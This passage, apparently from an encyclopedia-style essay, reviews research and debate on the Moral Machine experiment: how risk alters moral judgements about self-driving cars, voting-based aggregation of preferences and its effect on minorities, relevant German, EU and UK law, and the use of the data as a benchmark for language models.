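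Nyholm and Smids go further, according to Krügel's (2024) dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. They argue that moral judgements under risk differ in kind from judgements about outcomes that are certain. If they are right, the 40 million answers cannot be applied to real traffic at all. Krügel also cites Himmelreich, who doubts that a car would often be unable to avoid a crash yet still able to control whom it hits.

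In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) tested whether risk changes people's judgements in this way. Each of their 1,011 American participants judged one case. In the standard trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley and kill one person to save five. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% would. As the chance of escape rose to 20%, 50% and then 80%, support for diverting the trolley fell gradually to 49%. Krügel and Uhl found nearly the same pattern with an empty self-driving car that had to pass either five road workers or one. The risk to the single worker was always 1%, while the risk to the five varied from 1% down to 0.2%. When both risks were 1%, 90% wanted the car to pass the single worker.

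The 49% is close to the even split one would expect from people who care about expected deaths and find the two options equal. If five people have an 80% chance of escaping, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as from killing the one person for certain. But somebody who cared only about expected deaths would still have diverted the trolley when the five had a 50% chance of escaping, since 2.5 expected deaths is more than 1, and support had already begun to fall by then. So people appear to give some weight to the chance that nobody dies. Support changes smoothly with the chance of escape, which counts against the claim that risk makes moral judgement a different thing altogether.

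In an article with the same title as the dissertation, Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied ordinary driving instead of crashes. They showed 1,807 Germans a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles and let them slide it left or right in 99 steps. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position carried the lowest total risk, but participants moved the car away from whichever vehicle held more people, by roughly two steps for each extra passenger. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although this raised their own risk. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, by contrast, people were reluctant to buy a car that might sacrifice its passengers. However, accepting a slightly higher risk on a screen has no real consequences, and the researchers suggest repeating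 the study with money at stake.

In an earlier version, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that 4,104 people started the survey and that they excluded the 2,297 who got either of two comprehension questions wrong. The remaining participants understood the task, but the exclusions probably made them less typical of Germany. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found "strikingly similar" preferences about risk across cultures. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident.

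These results support the Moral Machine's finding that the number of lives matters to people, and show that it still matters when outcomes are uncertain. The experiments did not vary age or status, so they don't support the findings on those. Other studies found larger effects of uncertainty. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to program their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended on the risk of injury. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes experiments by Meder and colleagues in which participants knew only the odds of each outcome, or not even the odds. Participants tended to want the car to stay in its lane, and more so for a self-driving car than for a human driver. The preference for staying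 on course, the weakest in the 2018 results, may be much stronger when people don't know what a swerve will do.

### The statistical trolley problem

One of the Moral Machine team's two answers to the objection from certainty is that they had to keep the study manageable. That is fair, since adding even three levels of probability for each group would have multiplied the 26 million scenarios by nine. But this reason for leaving out probabilities doesn't make the results any easier to apply.

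The other answer is that outcomes become certain when the numbers are large enough. Azim Shariff, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example in Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018). A car drives with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. If it keeps slightly to the left, it is a little less likely to hit other vehicles and a little more likely to hit a cyclist. This hardly matters on any one trip, but over millions or billions of trips, the car's position will affect whether more cyclists or more passengers die. The team calls this the "statistical trolley problem". If moving over raised the chance of killing a cyclist by one in 100 million each time, somebody's advance decision to have cars do so would cause about 100 extra deaths over ten billion such moments.

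Carmakers do make choices of this kind. Krügel and Uhl cite a Google patent for adjusting a car's position in its lane, in which the car moves away from a large vehicle such as a truck even if this brings it closer to a smaller one. They accept that the Moral Machine's answers can apply to everyday traffic if read as statistical trolleys, but object that this reading hides a trade-off. A car may be able to have either fewer collisions or less deadly ones, and people's answers to a scenario in which somebody always dies cannot show which they would prefer.

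The bicycle lane example also shows a mismatch between the reply and the data. A car positioning itself in a lane can distinguish a cyclist from a truck, and connected cars might one day broadcast how many people they carry. But a car is unlikely to detect who is rich, and often won't reliably identify who is old. The Moral Machine had no cyclists. The closest comparison it measured was between pedestrians and passengers, and that effect was small and varied with who was answering.

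## Whether public preferences should guide machines

Even if the Moral Machine had measured exactly what people want from a driverless car, someone would still have to decide how to use the result. The weakest view is that policymakers should know what the public thinks. A stronger view is that public opinion should carry some weight when they choose the rules, and the strongest is that aggregated votes should decide. Critics mostly attack the strongest view, while Awad and his colleagues usually defend one of the weaker ones.

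### What the authors defend

In the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues write that policymakers should be, "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of how moral preferences differ between countries. That requires only awareness, but their suggestion that the three strongest preferences could serve as building blocks for machine ethics gives those preferences some weight.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) give a fuller defence in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*. They agree that policy experts, not a public vote, should settle these questions. But they argue that experts who overrule a popular view will have to justify themselves in public, and can't prepare for that unless they know what the view is. Citizens' preferences could also break the tie when experts disagree.

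One of their examples shows how a tie might arise. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for driverless cars would reduce this to 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs save 80 lives, but under the second, nearly all the benefit goes to people in cars. Safety engineering alone cannot settle which is better, so asking the public seems reasonable. The Moral Machine's answers do not settle it either, and the researchers call them only a starting point for studying such cases.

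Awad and colleagues also answer two practical complaints. One is that people in a real crash would not do what they say they would. Awad's team replies that this doesn't matter, because a car can be programmed to do what people think best when they have time to consider it. The other is that publicising these dilemmas could frighten people away from a safer technology. The team tested this by looking at people who had already come across the dilemmas and by showing them to others for the first time, and found no evidence of damage to trust in either case.

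In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, members of the team call the role of public preferences "modest yet valuable". They do not want the preferences "directly translated into policy or handed off to engineers", and suggest that governments survey representative samples of their own citizens. They compare crowdsourcing with opinion polls and with US agencies' public comment periods on proposed regulations. Agencies read those comments but are not bound by them.

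It is hard to object to policymakers knowing what people think. But letting public opinion decide whenever experts on ethics are split would give it a bigger role than it might seem, because those experts disagree about many of the questions that matter.

### A vote on every crash

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with the 2018 paper, describes a system that would use votes to decide what a self-driving car does in a dilemma. It draws on about 18.3 million choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors. The paper argues that when nobody can specify the correct ethical principles, a machine can use society's aggregated opinion instead. The car would consult the system only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle what to do.

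The system describes each possible outcome with a list of 23 numbers, *x*. These include how many there are of each of the twenty characters, how many characters there are in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. It then learns a preference vector for each visitor, which is a list of 23 weights, *β*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score for that visitor. People don't always choose the outcome with the higher score, so the model treats their choices as partly random:

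$$P(x \text{ chosen over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing either outcome, and a gap of 1 means an 84% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one. The algorithm looks for the weights that make each visitor's actual choices most likely. It then averages everyone's weights, and the car picks the outcome with the highest average score.

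Suppose a car follows the average of two voters' preferences. One voter gives 3 points for sparing a child and 1 for sparing an adult, and the other gives 2 points for each. The averages are 2.5 for a child and 1.5 for an adult. If the car must choose between one child and two adults, it spares the adults, by 3 points to 2.5, although the first voter would have spared the child.

Averaging makes the system fast enough for an emergency, and Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much accuracy it loses. They compared its decisions with those of a simulated election among the individual voter models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two possible outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. This agreement is little evidence that the models describe real people. Each visitor had made about 14 choices, fewer than the number of weights to be learned. In a simulation with ten features, the learned models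 picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 choices, and 92.4% when each made 100. The researchers accept that 14 may be too few and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" also proves that nearly all common voting rules would accept the outcome with the highest average score. But the proof applies to the averaged model, which treats the whole population as slightly random copies of one average voter. The rules agree because the averaging has already removed the lasting disagreements between people, so the proof doesn't settle which rule society should use when those disagreements remain.

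### What averaging does to minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined how averaging people's preferences affects a minority. They modelled a population of two groups, with identical preferences within each group, and calculated how often each group gets its way when the two disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disagreements than its share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart.

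Suppose, for example, that the two vectors are equally long and perpendicular, and that cases fall evenly in all directions. The groups then disagree in half of all cases. If one group has 60% of the people, the average vector lies 33.7 degrees from the majority's vector and 56.3 degrees from the minority's. The majority therefore wins 56.3/90 of the disagreements, or about 63%, and the minority, with 40% of the people, wins about 37%. A group with 80% of the people wins about 84%. The minority's shortfall is small in both cases, but if the vectors were 150 degrees apart, the 40% minority would win only about a quarter of the disagreements.

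Simple majority voting would be harsher on the minority, because the larger of these two groups would win the vote on every crash. Averaging honestly reported preferences therefore gives minorities some protection, though less than their numbers would justify.

That protection can disappear if people answer strategically. In the 60–40 example, the majority could report a vector tilted about 42 degrees from its real one, away from the minority's. The average would then match the majority's real preferences exactly. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disagreement at any stable point, where neither group can gain by changing the vector it reports. If the groups are close in size and hold nearly opposite views, no stable point exists.

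Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate because their answers did not control any cars, but they would have one if carmakers adopted the system. One remedy is to pick a person at random and follow their preferences. Each group then gets its way in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying, but critics of the method think it leaves too much to chance. Real populations don't divide into two uniform groups, so the percentages above are not forecasts. They do show that whoever chooses to average preferences also decides, on the voters' behalf, how much minorities should count.

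### From what people prefer to what is right

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He argues, among other things, that the law already governs the killing of innocent people and that a website's visitors cannot set it aside. He cites an English case from 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors faced murder charges after killing and eating their cabin boy to survive. He also cites a Manchester case in which doctors could separate conjoined twins, killing the weaker one, only after a long legal process. He calls settling such questions in advance for cars "naïveté of heroic proportions".

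Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, reply that laws can change, and that in a democracy the public's preferences may help to change them as long as the new laws respect constitutional rights. They add that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas lawmakers can write a rule for cars in advance. German criminal law might excuse a sailor who kills to save himself, but on the prevailing view it excuses only the person whose own life is in danger, so a programmer in an office has no such excuse. This reply seems to concede part of Harris's argument, since existing law gives programmers no ready permission to choose who dies and a legislature would have to decide whether to grant it.

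Harris also argues that public morality develops slowly, through history, art and personal experience, and that quick answers to something like a computer game are no substitute. He compares the experiment to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues accept that majorities can be wrong but point out that philosophers can be too. Research has found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the order or wording of the cases. Paulo and colleagues also accept that some majorities should not count, and that a vote to spare the elderly would not settle the matter if 70% of the population were elderly and voted for it. Their argument is a good defence of giving public opinion some weight, but it is also a reason not to let votes decide, since something other than a vote has to determine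 which majorities to disregard.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) object in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that factual premises alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. The fact that most visitors would spare a child does not by itself show that cars ought to. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that machines ought to reflect human preferences. They reject that premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have accepted slavery.

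Kim and colleagues consider a culture that places less value on members of an ethnic minority. Cars that followed its preferences would discriminate against that minority. A designer could prevent this by leaving ethnicity out of the scenarios, but that would be the designer's own ethical choice, and the results would no longer describe the culture accurately. Kim and colleagues concede that using the data only to summarise what people prefer involves no fallacy.

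"The Moral Machine Experiment" is compatible with all of this, because its case for consulting the public doesn't depend on machines copying whatever people prefer. It argues that citizens may refuse cars whose rules they reject, which could delay a technology that saves lives. One could also argue that citizens deserve a say when several rules are morally acceptable. Both arguments contain moral premises that need defending, but these premises are much more plausible than the one Kim and his co-authors reject.

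Etienne, in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, goes further and calls theories of computational social choice, the field behind the voting system, a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022) explains Etienne's reasons in a summary that shares the paper's title. Visitors gave their first reactions instead of reasoning about what was right, and "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". People normally settle moral questions by debating them, not by adding up votes. Etienne also thinks that because a car is not a moral agent, the chain of responsibility breaks when it makes an ethical decision. He would leave such decisions to human drivers.

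Noothigattu and his co-authors expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out across many voters. Combining many votes may cancel out random mistakes, but not a bias that most voters share. The website's visitors favoured people of higher status in the crash scenarios, yet most chose equal treatment when they could set a slider.

A better reply is to ask people who know the subject. Some of the same researchers helped build a voting system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Consulting such people answers Etienne's complaint about uninformed voters, but it doesn't supply the debate he wants. His worry about responsibility seems easier to answer. The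 decision can't be left to a human driver when the car has none, but a legislature that adopts a rule can be held to account for it, whether or not it consulted a survey first.

### What the law requires

A German government commission of experts published ethical rules for automated driving in 2017, a year before the Moral Machine paper appeared. Rule 9 forbids cars to distinguish between people by personal features such as age or gender when an accident is unavoidable. The Moral Machine's visitors, however, spared the younger group in about three-quarters of choices. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many people would accept equal treatment if offered it. The commission and the public agreed on saving humans before animals.

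Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, sees nothing wrong with trusting specialists but regrets that the commission did not give citizens a chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. The essay in Behavioral Scientist cites Rule 9 as an example of such a disagreement. The rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another but allows general programming to reduce the number of injuries. The essay treats these as contradictory opinions and suggests that public preferences could decide between them.

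The contradiction is less clear than the essay implies. The rule says only that such programming "may be justifiable", and a program that reduces total injuries can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash. It is much harder to say what the rule permits when a car is already heading for five people and could hit one instead.

Germany has since made the ban on using personal features binding. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in approved areas and requires their accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority. If a system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The act has no rule on whether the car may hit one person to save five, and Paulo and colleagues describe the regulation of these dilemmas as still ambiguous.

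The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban and also forbids manufacturers to put the lives of people inside the car above those of people outside it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not rank victims and calls for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A carmaker that programmed its cars to favor the young, as Moral Machine participants did, would break the law in Germany, however many people shared that preference.

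### A yardstick for language models

Researchers also use the data to score language models by how closely the models' answers match the public's, either worldwide or country by country. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* reports that larger models generally come closer to the worldwide averages.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that using dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake. A benchmark is a dataset with a measure of performance on it, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. This works for photographs because they have correct labels. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no clear answer, and Foot wrote about her tram to clarify the ethics of abortion. LaCroix argues that scoring a machine against survey answers treats public opinion as moral fact.

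Judging a model by how closely it matches public preferences can give odd results. The worldwide age effect is 0.49. A model that ignored age, as German law requires of cars, would have an effect of 0 and differ from the public by 0.49, while a model that always sacrificed the older group would have an effect of 1 and differ by 0.51. The two would score almost equally on this attribute. To match the public exactly, a model would have to spare the older group about a quarter of the time. Using national scores raises a different problem, because a model that moved closer to Mexico's strong preference for the young would move away from China's weak one.

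People who think there are no moral facts might reply to LaCroix that agreement with the public is the closest anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. He grants this but says it misses his point, which is that researchers often believe they are measuring ethics when they are measuring opinion. He worries that companies will call a car ethical because it scores well on a set of trolley problems.

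His objection is convincing as a criticism of what the scores are called, but less convincing as a reason not to collect them, because some of the website's scenarios are hardly dilemmas. If a model regularly chose to save a cat instead of a child, its developers would want to know, and they wouldn't need a theory of ethics to recognize the error.
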